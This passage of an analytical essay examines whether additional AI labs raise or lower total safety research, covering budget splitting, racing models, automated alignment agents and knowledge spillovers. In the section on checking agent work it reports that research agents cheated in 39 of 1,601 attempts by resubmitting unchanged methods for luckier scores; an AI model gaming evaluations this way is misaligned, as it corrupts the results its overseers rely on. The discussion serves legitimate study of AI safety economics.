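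Prices could easily rise by more than that. If a 1 percent rise in pay attracts 1 percent more researchers, then spending 20 percent more increases the number of researchers by about 9.5 percent and their pay by about 9.5 percent, and the total falls to 21.9. If nobody else can do the work at any salary, pay rises by the full 20 percent and the total falls to 20. Spending on safety research still goes up slightly in both cases. These losses should shrink over several years, as higher pay draws people from neighbouring fields and chip makers expand.

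Higher chip prices affect capability research too, so their effect on safety is less obvious. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning the contest equals its share of total performance. If X is the computing power it spends on safety and Y is what it spends on performance, then

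performance = B·Y^h

safety = A·X^g/performance^θ

Here safety means the odds that the developer's system causes no disaster. A and B are constants, the exponents g and h describe how fast safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

Doubling both X and Y multiplies a developer's safety by 2^(g − θh). If g and h are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19 percent when θ = 0.5 but get 16 percent worse when θ = 1.5, because at the higher value the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Jensen and colleagues accordingly find that when developers are alike, more expensive computing power makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than g/h, and less likely if θ is smaller.

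A new lab that drives up chip prices could therefore make the existing labs' systems safer by making them weaker, but those labs might well do less safety research than before. People who want shared findings could disagree with people who want fewer disasters about whether the new lab helped.

Jensen and colleagues also consider making chips cheaper for only one developer. A modest discount can lower safety, but a large enough one brings the chance of a disaster close to zero, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can turn its attention to safety. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that also values performance for its own sake would keep trying to improve it. Favouring a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often makes things worse. The model is a limited guide to adding labs because its results come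 from numerical solutions for two developers, at a finite set of test values, and no developer can enter or leave. Each developer also produces safety only for its own system, so neither benefits from the other's findings.

### What small teams lose

Dividing a pool can also reduce the number of findings each dollar produces. Suppose 20 safety projects are worth doing and the pool can fund all of them. One lab would do each project once. If five labs each choose four at random, without knowing one another's plans, they cover about 13 distinct projects on average and spend the rest of the pool on repeats. Real labs specialise, so they probably duplicate less work than this, and some repetition is useful as a check on the first result.

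Fixed overhead adds to the loss. If every safety team needs 5 units' worth of tools and test environments before it can run an experiment, one team would leave 95 of a pool of 100 units for experiments, five would leave 75, and ten would leave 50.

The largest fixed cost is the frontier model itself. Safety researchers can do a lot with small models, but their results may not carry over to large ones. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a team of AI agents found a training method that worked extremely well on a small open-weight model. Anthropic's staff then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems, and found no statistically significant improvement. They tested only that idea and used a simple scoring method, so the failure may not mean much. Still, a researcher without a frontier model could not have discovered it. If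 a pool of chips is just large enough to train two frontier models, dividing it evenly among five labs leaves none of them with a frontier model to study.

### What independent attempts gain

More labs may also try more approaches. If four labs each try a different approach to a problem, and each approach has an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. If all four try the same approach, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance stays at 20 percent.

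When four labs split a fixed pool equally, each has a quarter of the resources and so a lower chance of success than one lab with the whole pool. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds can still be higher. If the single lab has a 40 percent chance, four independent labs match it when each has a 12 percent chance, slightly more than a quarter of 40.

A large lab could also run four approaches itself, so the case for separate labs depends on whether it would. Anthropic's experiment with the agents is a small test of this. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had the agents try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers each method closed. Two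 human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and closed 23 percent of the gap.

Nine agents, all built on Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in parallel and shared their findings on a forum. When each started from a different research direction, the team recovered 97 percent in five days. Nine agents without assigned directions soon settled on a few similar ideas, but still finished with almost triple the human result. So copies of one researcher tend to converge, but assigning them different directions was enough to prevent it, and someone in a single large lab could do that.

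Variety helped less in a later experiment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five agents look for ways to train known faults out of models. Giving the agents different directions written by human researchers did not improve their results, and teams that explored more widely did no better. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, 98 percent of the agents' methods were of one type. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel ideas, the winning method performed much better in a behavioural audit for power seeking but worse in one for sycophancy.

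The two experiments' results may differ because researchers already know roughly how to reduce sycophancy, so trying other methods often wastes effort. If so, variety would help most on problems that nobody knows how to solve. Neither experiment compared separate organisations, and if labs hire from the same small group of people and read the same papers, having more of them may add less variety than expected.

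Sharing also mattered in the later experiment. A team working on sycophancy closed 23.3 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score when it had the forum, but 17.1 percent when it didn't. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that five secretive labs learn less than five teams in the same lab.

### One project or several

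Davidson and Hadshar, in an essay for the research group Forethought, ask whether the West should have a single project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). This would mean merging all existing projects or closing all but the leading one. A merger would pool the projects' chips, which they think would speed up AGI development if nothing else changed. But a single project might be more bureaucratic and less innovative. It would also lose rivals' incentive to publish safety work to look more responsible than one another.

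Davidson and Hadshar expect rising training costs to reduce the number of projects, though not necessarily to one. A second project can afford to enter if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training, even though its training run may largely repeat the first. Suppose AI services bring in $30 billion in total and a frontier model costs $10 billion to train. One project would have $20 billion left after training, two would have $10 billion left between them, and three would have nothing. Labs pay for safety research out of what is left, so new entrants can use up the money for it even if every lab cares about safety as much as before. However, Davidson and Hadshar point out that competition may increase innovation by enough to outweigh the additional training cost.

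One reader of the essay objected to the argument about independent attempts, saying that each project is also another chance to build a dangerous system, and that a single one could be catastrophic. One of the essay's authors replied that a single responsible project could also rescue the others, by finding and sharing a solution to alignment or by producing convincing evidence that standard training methods are dangerous. As an invented example, suppose each project independently has a 20 percent chance of finding a solution and a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Going from five projects to six then raises the chance of at least one solution from 67 to 74 percent and the chance of at least one catastrophe from 23 to 26 percent.

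The extra solution helps only if it arrives in time and other projects can use it. The objector doubted that companies would share something so valuable, because he thought the safety research they had shared mostly had no direct use in products.

Other readers disagreed about why progress in nuclear fusion was slow. One argued that it slowed when funders concentrated on a single reactor design, the tokamak, and neglected alternatives that might have been better. Another thought fusion had been too hard without later advances in materials and electronics. Because even the facts of this case are disputed, it is weak evidence about AI.

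Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is very unclear whether a single project would be better, but their best guess is that it would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power. In the later discussion, the author who had defended independent attempts thought two projects were probably better than one, and probably also better than six. This judgment was about all the risks together, so the best number for shared safety research could be different.

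### How many people and chips work on safety

The latest count of safety staff comes from Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The labs would not give Olson any figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent of the four labs' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

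OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures. Anthropic objected that safety work is part of all its key teams, which is a fair objection to any count based on job descriptions. But Glass.ai also included temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties (programmes that pay for reports of flaws). Even if the true number is twice as high, the pool is small. A new lab that hired 50 safety researchers from these four would take more than one in eight of those Glass.ai found.

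The number of people doing technical AI safety research full time, inside and outside the labs, grew from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or about 26 percent a year, according to rough estimates. New researchers can also become useful fairly quickly. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 people they describe as experienced, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. None of this shows how many more people would enter the field if one more lab were hiring, which is what φ depends on.

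Figures for chips are harder to find. The best-known commitment is OpenAI's 20 percent pledge of 2023. When Leike left in May 2024, he complained publicly that safety had come second to new products, and OpenAI dissolved the team behind the pledge the same month. Even a lab that kept such a promise could end up giving safety a small share, because the promise covers only the lab's stock of chips at one date. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year. If a lab's stock of chips grew that fast, 20 percent of one year's stock would be 5 percent of the next year's.

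### AI agents as safety researchers

AI agents can now do some safety research, which may make the number of human researchers less important. Chen and colleagues assigned five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and power seeking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and applied it to a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on a single Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. It then received scores on several safety tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities didn't count.

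For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model's behaviour on a safety test they had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The human researchers had up to eight hours each and proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

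Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid the humans $150 an hour. The $4 excludes the cost of chips for the experiments. Wen and colleagues put the cost of their own agents at $22 an hour, including chips.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a lab's real work, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment, not far below the 72 percent scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The score covers only the ten failures in the study. A new lab could rent the same agent but could not have run this experiment, because it has no access to Anthropic's unfinished models.

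### From a shortage of people to a shortage of chips

Wen and colleagues describe their agents as a way to turn computing power into alignment progress, and suggest that thousands of them could in principle do months of human research in hours. At $22 an hour, almost seven agent-hours cost as much as one hour of a human researcher's time. If labs relied on such agents, they would compete for chips instead of researchers.

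Using AI agents for safety research should in one respect help new labs add to the total. A new lab with money could rent agents instead of hiring another lab's safety team, and the supply of chips seems to grow faster than the supply of safety researchers, so φ would be higher for this kind of work. But chips have more competing uses than safety researchers do. The chips that run an agent working on jailbreaks could instead serve customers or train the lab's next model, and those uses bring in money sooner.

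The work that agents do well today needs few chips. Training with about 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours per failure, which a university could afford. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when AI systems work on a task for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. Chips would be scarce for this work, and dividing them among more labs would leave each lab with fewer long runs.

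People would still be scarce, but now because somebody has to check the results. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score. Anthropic expects evaluation to replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck. Both experiments used problems with a clear numerical score, and much of alignment research has none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on such problems, agents may produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A lab could then believe its next system was safe when it wasn't, even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone.

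If a person can check 50 agent-hours of work in an hour, each hour of checking costs $150 for the person and $1,100 for the agents. Labs would spend 88 percent of the money on agents but could not do more research without more people. A sixth lab that brought thousands of new chips but hired its checkers from the other five would not change the total amount of checked research.

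## How the contest to be first changes the share spent on safety

The examples so far leave out the race to build a powerful AI system before anyone else does. A lab in a race may spend a smaller share of its budget on safety, and an even smaller share when another lab joins.

A fall in the share of lab budgets spent on safety doesn't have to reduce total safety spending. Suppose five labs with equal budgets each spend 10 percent on safety, and a sixth arrives with a budget of the same size. Total safety spending rises unless the race pushes the share below about 8.3 percent, a fall of one sixth. If the six labs instead split the original five labs' combined budget, any fall in the share reduces the total.

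### What the race argument assumes

The argument rests on four premises. Speed and safety draw on the same resources, so a lab that puts more into one has less for the other. The lab that arrives first gains a benefit the others don't. If any lab causes a disaster, all of them suffer. Each lab takes into account only part of the harm its own speed may cause.

Labs have a reason to cut safety work in a race only if that work slows them down and arriving first brings a reward. The shared harm from unsafe AI gives all labs a reason to slow down, but a lab that ignores part of that harm will go faster than the labs would jointly choose.

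These premises don't include the number of labs. Economists have added it in different ways, and they disagree about whether another lab makes the race more dangerous.

### Cutting precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n labs racing to create the first powerful AI. Each lab has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution q between 0 and 1. The lab with the highest score, c − q, wins. Its system then works with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster. A lab values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a lab doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

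In this model, safety slows a lab down because a higher q lowers its score. If μ is large, capability decides most races, so a lab gains little by reducing safety.

Suppose that no lab knows anyone's capability, including its own, so that all labs choose the same q. If one lab lowers its precaution by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth qe, so the gain is εqe/μ. But the lab had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its system is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

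q = μ/(en)

If this value is more than 1, labs take full precautions. The number of labs affects it only by changing how much a lab loses by cutting precautions. With more labs, each one is less likely to be the lab whose precautions matter, so it loses less by cutting them. When e and μ are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two labs, 80 percent with five and 83 percent with six.

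Five labs therefore choose a precaution of 1/5 each and six choose 1/6, so the total is 1 in both cases. If precaution stood for the share of a budget spent on safety research, a sixth lab would cut every lab's share by exactly one sixth, which is the break-even point for total safety spending when each lab brings its own budget. This interpretation goes well beyond the model, in which a lab's precaution protects only its own system and can't be used by other labs.

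### What labs know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also consider labs that know only their own capability and labs that know everyone's. In the first case, the weaker labs take greater risks. In the second, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best lab and the runner-up. If the leader chooses precaution q, the runner-up can catch up by lowering its own precaution to q − Δ, and its system would then work with probability q − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)q to the runner-up, so it stays behind as long as q is no more than Δ/e. This is the most precaution the leader can take without being overtaken. With n labs the average gap is μ/(n + 1), so the top two tend to be closer together when there are more labs.

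With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What labs know | μ = 1, two labs | μ = 1, five labs | μ = 5, two labs | μ = 5, five labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that labs in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Adding labs usually increases the danger, except when labs know only their own capability and capability matters a lot for winning. In that case only weak labs take risks, and with more labs the winner is less likely to be weak. They don't take this as a reason to split labs up, because the new labs would have to forget what they knew about each other.

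*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development at different levels of private risk. As its title indicates, those who turned to unsafe development were the ones who had fallen behind. This is more consistent with weaker labs cutting corners than with the leader doing so, although a stylised game is weak evidence about companies.

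Information can also make a race safer if labs can react to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that keep developing until they stop for good. The risk of disaster lasts as long as at least one of them continues. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither will go past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If the firms learn of each other's stopping slowly enough, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

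Faster news also has a drawback, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can change their speed at any time and resume after a pause. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

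These results are consistent with the older one. Labs in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once, so they can use information about rivals only to judge how much risk they need to take. Firms in the newer models can respond to a rival's restraint by showing restraint themselves.

### A fixed pool that shifts toward speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to addressing how much safety work an industry does. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they spend a smaller share of it on safety.

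Any money that labs shift to speed comes out of safety, so the industry's total spending on safety falls. In the earlier fixed-pool example, labs weren't racing, but the total still fell because they relied on one another's research. Both effects could occur in a real industry.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms race even then. In a summary by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

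An invented example shows how firms can end up racing even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, that every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent whoever wins. Even for the winner, AGI has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. But a firm that stays out while four others race still expects to lose 20. If it joins them and has a one in five chance of winning, it expects to lose only 18.4, so it joins.

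Governments may face a similar problem. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) asks why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AGI while acknowledging that AGI could fail catastrophically. The standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that they would wait. Tan models their rivalry as a contest to move first, in which the possible loss includes general ruin as well as the money invested.

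In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer because firms spend more on safety as well as on speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. For safety research, this would mean that the same money does more good at a few labs than spread over many, even before counting duplicated work.

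### How much delay a racing lab accepts

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff period that begins with an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety, chooses a share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. The period lasts 18 months when the capability research share is 50 percent.

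A slower lab spends more months at each level of capability, which adds danger, but it also reaches each level with more safety knowledge. In the baseline, the extra knowledge matters more, so delay reduces the danger. Gan measures danger by the hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. The hazards of all months add up to H, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. One more month of delay lowers H by V, which Gan calls the value of a month.

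Consider a lab that could arrive a month earlier than its rivals. In the baseline each of n labs carries 1/n of the industry's hazard, so the earlier arrival costs the lab V/n. In return it gets its payoff a month sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate r. It also improves its odds of a commercial prize that only one lab wins. That improvement is worth κ(n − 1)π/n, where κ measures how much a month's head start helps and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both by n gives

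V = nr + κ(n − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers H by at least the hurdle. With three labs, r is 0.25 percent a month, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5, so the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, the hurdle would be only r, because labs that move together bear the whole hazard between them and none gains on the others.

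The hurdle rises with the number of labs. Each lab carries a smaller part of the hazard, and it has more rivals to take the prize from. (The prize's share π falls, because each new lab also has a business of its own to lose, but (n − 1)π still rises.)

| | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
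| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed the size of the prize, and then chose κ so that three labs would settle on 50 percent. The row for three labs is therefore an input, and none of the results are forecasts. The model also gives no value to revenue from customers, so four labs put 95 percent of their computing power into research and 5 percent into safety, leaving none for customers. No real lab could operate that way.

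Gan has to hold the safety share fixed because labs that could choose it would move all their customers' computing power into safety at no loss. The model therefore can't show whether having more labs leads each one to spend a smaller share on safety, and it is more informative about risk than about the volume of research.

In the model, each lab gains 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month and ends the takeoff period with 2.4 units if there are two labs, 1.6 if there are three and 1.3 if there are four. The totals across all labs are 4.8, 4.7 and 5.0 units. Going from two labs to four hardly changes the total, because more labs work on safety but for fewer months, while the knowledge protecting each system falls by almost half. The model assumes that each lab learns alone. Sharing would bring each lab's knowledge closer to the total, except where labs had learned the same things.

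### Which premise does the work

In Gan's model, three labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. This result requires both that faster labs are more likely to win the prize and that each lab ignores some of the hazard from its own research. Gan tests these premises by removing each in turn. If the prize went to a random lab regardless of speed, the labs would put 0.33 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. If labs still competed for the prize but each took into account all the hazard from its own research, they would put in 3.1 percent, and the chance would be 33 percent.

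The relative effects of the contest and impatience depend on how dangerous the technology is. The contest explains 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over both orders of removing the two causes. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, it explains 44 percent. If that chance is below about 12 percent, impatience alone would take labs past the 50 percent research share, even without a prize.

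Gan also considers labs that publish all their capability findings immediately. Every lab then works from the same frontier, so none can win the prize by moving faster. Each lab's research changes the arrival date and the hazard for all labs in the same proportion, so a lab weighs the whole hazard against the whole benefit of arriving sooner. The labs therefore slow down to the pace of the common rule. If they published only their safety findings, they would still compete to be first.

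Real publication falls well short of this. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, labs hold some research back, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The result is useful mainly as a check on the logic, since it shows that having many labs doesn't have to cause a race if none can get ahead.

Slowing down helps less when only one lab does it. If one of Gan's three labs slowed to 0.06 percent, its rivals would slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to safer development. In Gan's model with n labs, a small slowdown by one lab leads its rivals to slow too only if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times a lab's existing business. That threshold is 0 for two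 labs, 3 for three and 15 for five. With more labs, rivals are therefore more likely to speed up when one lab slows down.

### Why two rivals can be the worst case

A year earlier, Polborn, one of the three economists who developed the fixed-pool model, had reached a different result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe occurs if the least restricted technology crosses an unknown threshold. If no catastrophe occurs, the players compete for a prize, and stronger technology improves a player's chance of winning.

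All players end up with equally loose restrictions. A player with tighter restrictions than its rivals would lower its chance of winning without making anyone safer, since only the loosest restrictions matter. In the best equilibrium, if it stops short of maximum recklessness,

d·v·(n − 1)/n² = E·(1 + v/n)

Here v is the value of the prize compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and d measures how decisive a technical advantage is. E is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when a player loosens its restrictions by 1 percent.

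The left side is the gain from a little more recklessness. It is proportional to (n − 1)/n², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. It falls because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals. On the right side, 1 is the loss from the catastrophe itself, and v/n is the expected prize that the player would also lose. Polborn points out that the main loss doesn't shrink as players join, because dying is just as bad for a player however many others die.

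In Polborn's numerical example, with v = 0.1 and d = 30, a player with no rivals would take no risk, but the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent with two players, 39 percent with three, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten.

Polborn proves this result only for prizes worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe, and it applies only to the best equilibrium. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium too, since a player gains nothing by being the only careful one. The most reckless player also determines how much risk the others take. If a third player joins the two in the example and values the prize twice as highly as they do, the chance of catastrophe rises from 42 to 56 percent. In this model, adding labs therefore reduces the risk only if the newcomers value winning no more than the existing labs do.

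Gan's formula also contains (n − 1)/n², though less visibly, as the rate at which a month's head start improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. Gan and Polborn reach opposite results mostly because they count the danger differently. In Polborn's model, a player that goes slightly further than the rest is responsible for all of the added danger. In Gan's baseline, each lab is responsible for only 1/n of the hazard, so as n grows, its incentive to be cautious shrinks faster than its incentive to hurry.

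Gan also tries an alternative that fixes each lab's hazard at a third of the hazard in the three-lab baseline, however many labs there are. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Each lab races hardest when there are three, and its pace falls as more join, much as in Polborn's model. But each additional lab also adds its own hazard, so five labs together carry two and a half times the hazard of two labs racing at the same pace. Gan finds that total risk rises with each lab added from one to five.

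| Model | Gain in the chance of winning from slightly more speed | Part of the added danger a lab counts | Recklessness of each lab as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, labs know nothing | Same for any n | 1/n | Rises |
| Gan, total hazard fixed | Falls with (n − 1)/n² | 1/n | Rises |
| Gan, hazard fixed per lab | Falls with (n − 1)/n² | One third | Rises up to three labs, then falls |
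| Polborn | Falls with (n − 1)/n² | All | Falls from two labs on |

The pressure to take risks also depends on what a lab stands to lose. If a catastrophe cost a lab only its profits, the 1 in Polborn's formula would disappear. The loss would then shrink as labs divided the market, and the pressure to take risks would grow with (n − 1)/n, which rises from 0.5 for two labs to 0.8 for five. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that disaster wipes out only profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that the limit on how far firms go also exists with more than two firms. In their example of firms competing for market share, extending the formula from two firms to five moves that limit from 3.5 to 4.3 units of time.

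How another lab changes the share spent on safety therefore depends partly on whether lab leaders fear for their lives or for their profits. Whether one lab's use of safety research reduces its value to other labs also depends on this distinction.

Both ways of counting danger seem partly right for AI. One badly controlled system could be enough for a catastrophe, as in Polborn's model, but a lab that is behind can also cause one, in which case every additional lab adds danger. Neither possibility is a reason to think more labs make the world safer overall, unless they also make the most reckless lab more careful.

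### Does safety research cost speed?

All these models assume that a lab gives up speed for safety, but safety research may slow a lab only slightly. The formulas in Gan's model imply that a lab that moved its entire 5 percent for safety into capability research would finish about 16 days sooner in an 18-month race. Its chance of winning the prize against two equal rivals would rise from 33.3 to 34.2 percent. The lab could gain more by diverting computing power from its customers, although it would lose revenue.

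Postponing a release by three months to run more tests shortens a lab's lead by almost six times as much as its whole safety budget does. Racing should therefore discourage delays and lengthy testing more than it discourages safety research, and the models in which racing has the largest effects are mostly about delay. The estimate for the safety budget counts only chips. If a lab's best researchers could work on either safety or capabilities, moving them to capabilities might save far more than 16 days.

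Some safety work may even help a lab to win. Customers may prefer a model that behaves reliably, and a lab that understands its model's faults may be able to release it sooner. Suppose that in Armstrong and colleagues' model a fraction b of what precaution costs in speed comes back in this way, so that the score is c − (1 − b)q. Labs that know nothing about capabilities then choose

q = μ/(en(1 − b))

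With e and μ at 1, five labs face an 80 percent chance of disaster when b is 0 and a 60 percent chance when b is 0.5. Five labs take full precautions once b reaches 0.8, but ten do so only once it reaches 0.9. The more labs there are, the more safety has to help a lab compete before they all take full precautions. If safer systems were also the fastest to build and sell, b would be at least 1, and every lab would take full precautions however many there were.

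The value of b must differ between kinds of research. If Trout is right, it is high for work on hallucinations and low for work on rare catastrophes. The race probably does the least harm to research that helps sell products, which labs also have the least reason to share. Total safety work could then stay fairly steady while the part that other labs can use declines.

Regulation could raise b for research that customers don't reward. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. A lab under such a rule would have to do safety research to go faster. The forecasters estimated that the rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent, but this is a judgment about one scenario and isn't based on data.

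More safety research may also lead labs to race faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept the same pace. But the labs raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Labs also race faster when each is forced to give a quarter of its computing power to safety. They use all their remaining computing power to race, but the chance of catastrophe still falls to 54 percent.

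In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes restraint easier. Safety improves at a steady rate that neither firm controls, and there is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within the limit that safety allows. If safety improves faster, firms that keep to this limit can improve their products faster too, so they give up less profit by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and adjust, whereas Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period.

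Safety research therefore seems more likely to slow a race when labs can see what their rivals are doing, but even then it may not. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, firms race at full speed even if safety advances almost as fast as they do.

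## Spillovers between labs and the decision to publish

In Gan's model, each lab learns only from its own safety research, while in the earlier budget examples every lab can use everything the others find. Real labs fall between these extremes. They publish some of their findings, a few more spread when researchers change employers, and the rest stay private. The amount that spreads affects how much research labs want to do. Labs partly choose this amount, and a new competitor may change their choice.

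### Leaks with and without lost customers

The spillover rate β is the fraction of one lab's findings that another lab can use without paying for them. A lab's usable knowledge is then

z = own research + β × the other labs' research

At β = 0 each lab has only its own findings, and at β = 1 every lab has the findings of all the labs. The formula assumes that no two labs find the same thing.

In an invented example, a lab with usable knowledge z gains 100·ln z and pays 1 for each unit of research it does. One more unit of knowledge is worth 100/z to the lab, so it does research until z reaches 100, regardless of who produced the knowledge. If β is 0.5 and the n labs are alike, each does 100/(1 + 0.5(n − 1)) units.

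In a second version, each unit of research that reaches a rival also costs the lab that produced it 0.2, perhaps because some customers who wanted the safer model can now buy one elsewhere. With β at 0.5, each rival then adds 0.1 to the cost of a unit of research.

| Labs | Total spending, harmless leaks | Usable by each lab | Total spending, costly leaks | Usable by each lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
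| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 133 | 100 | 121 | 91 |
| 3 | 150 | 100 | 125 | 83 |
| 5 | 167 | 100 | 119 | 71 |
| 10 | 182 | 100 | 96 | 53 |

When leaks are harmless, five labs together spend two thirds more than one lab did, but none of them knows more than the lone lab knew, because the extra spending only makes up for the findings that don't reach the other labs. If the five labs took into account how their research benefits one another, each would do 100 units of research and have 300 units to use.

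When leaks are costly, total research spending peaks at three labs, and ten labs together spend less than a single lab would alone. Usable knowledge falls with each lab that enters.

In the second version, each lab also has a reason to keep its findings secret. With five labs, each has a net gain of 393. If one of them stopped its own leaks but could still use half of what the others found, it would do 52 units of research instead of 24, and its gain would rise to 408. If all five stopped their leaks, each would have to do 100 units itself, and its gain would fall to 361. Each lab would then know 100 units instead of 71, but total spending would rise from 119 to 500.

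### Models of competing firms

Economists have studied this problem mostly for firms that do research to lower their production costs. Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, used the same definition of usable knowledge and pointed out that leaks weaken each firm's incentive to do research but also make knowledge cheaper for the industry as a whole. The industry has to do n/(1 + β(n − 1)) units of research to give each of n firms one unit of usable knowledge. For five firms, that is 5 units at β = 0, 1.7 at β = 0.5 and 1 at β = 1. Spence argued that subsidies could restore the incentive without giving up the savings.

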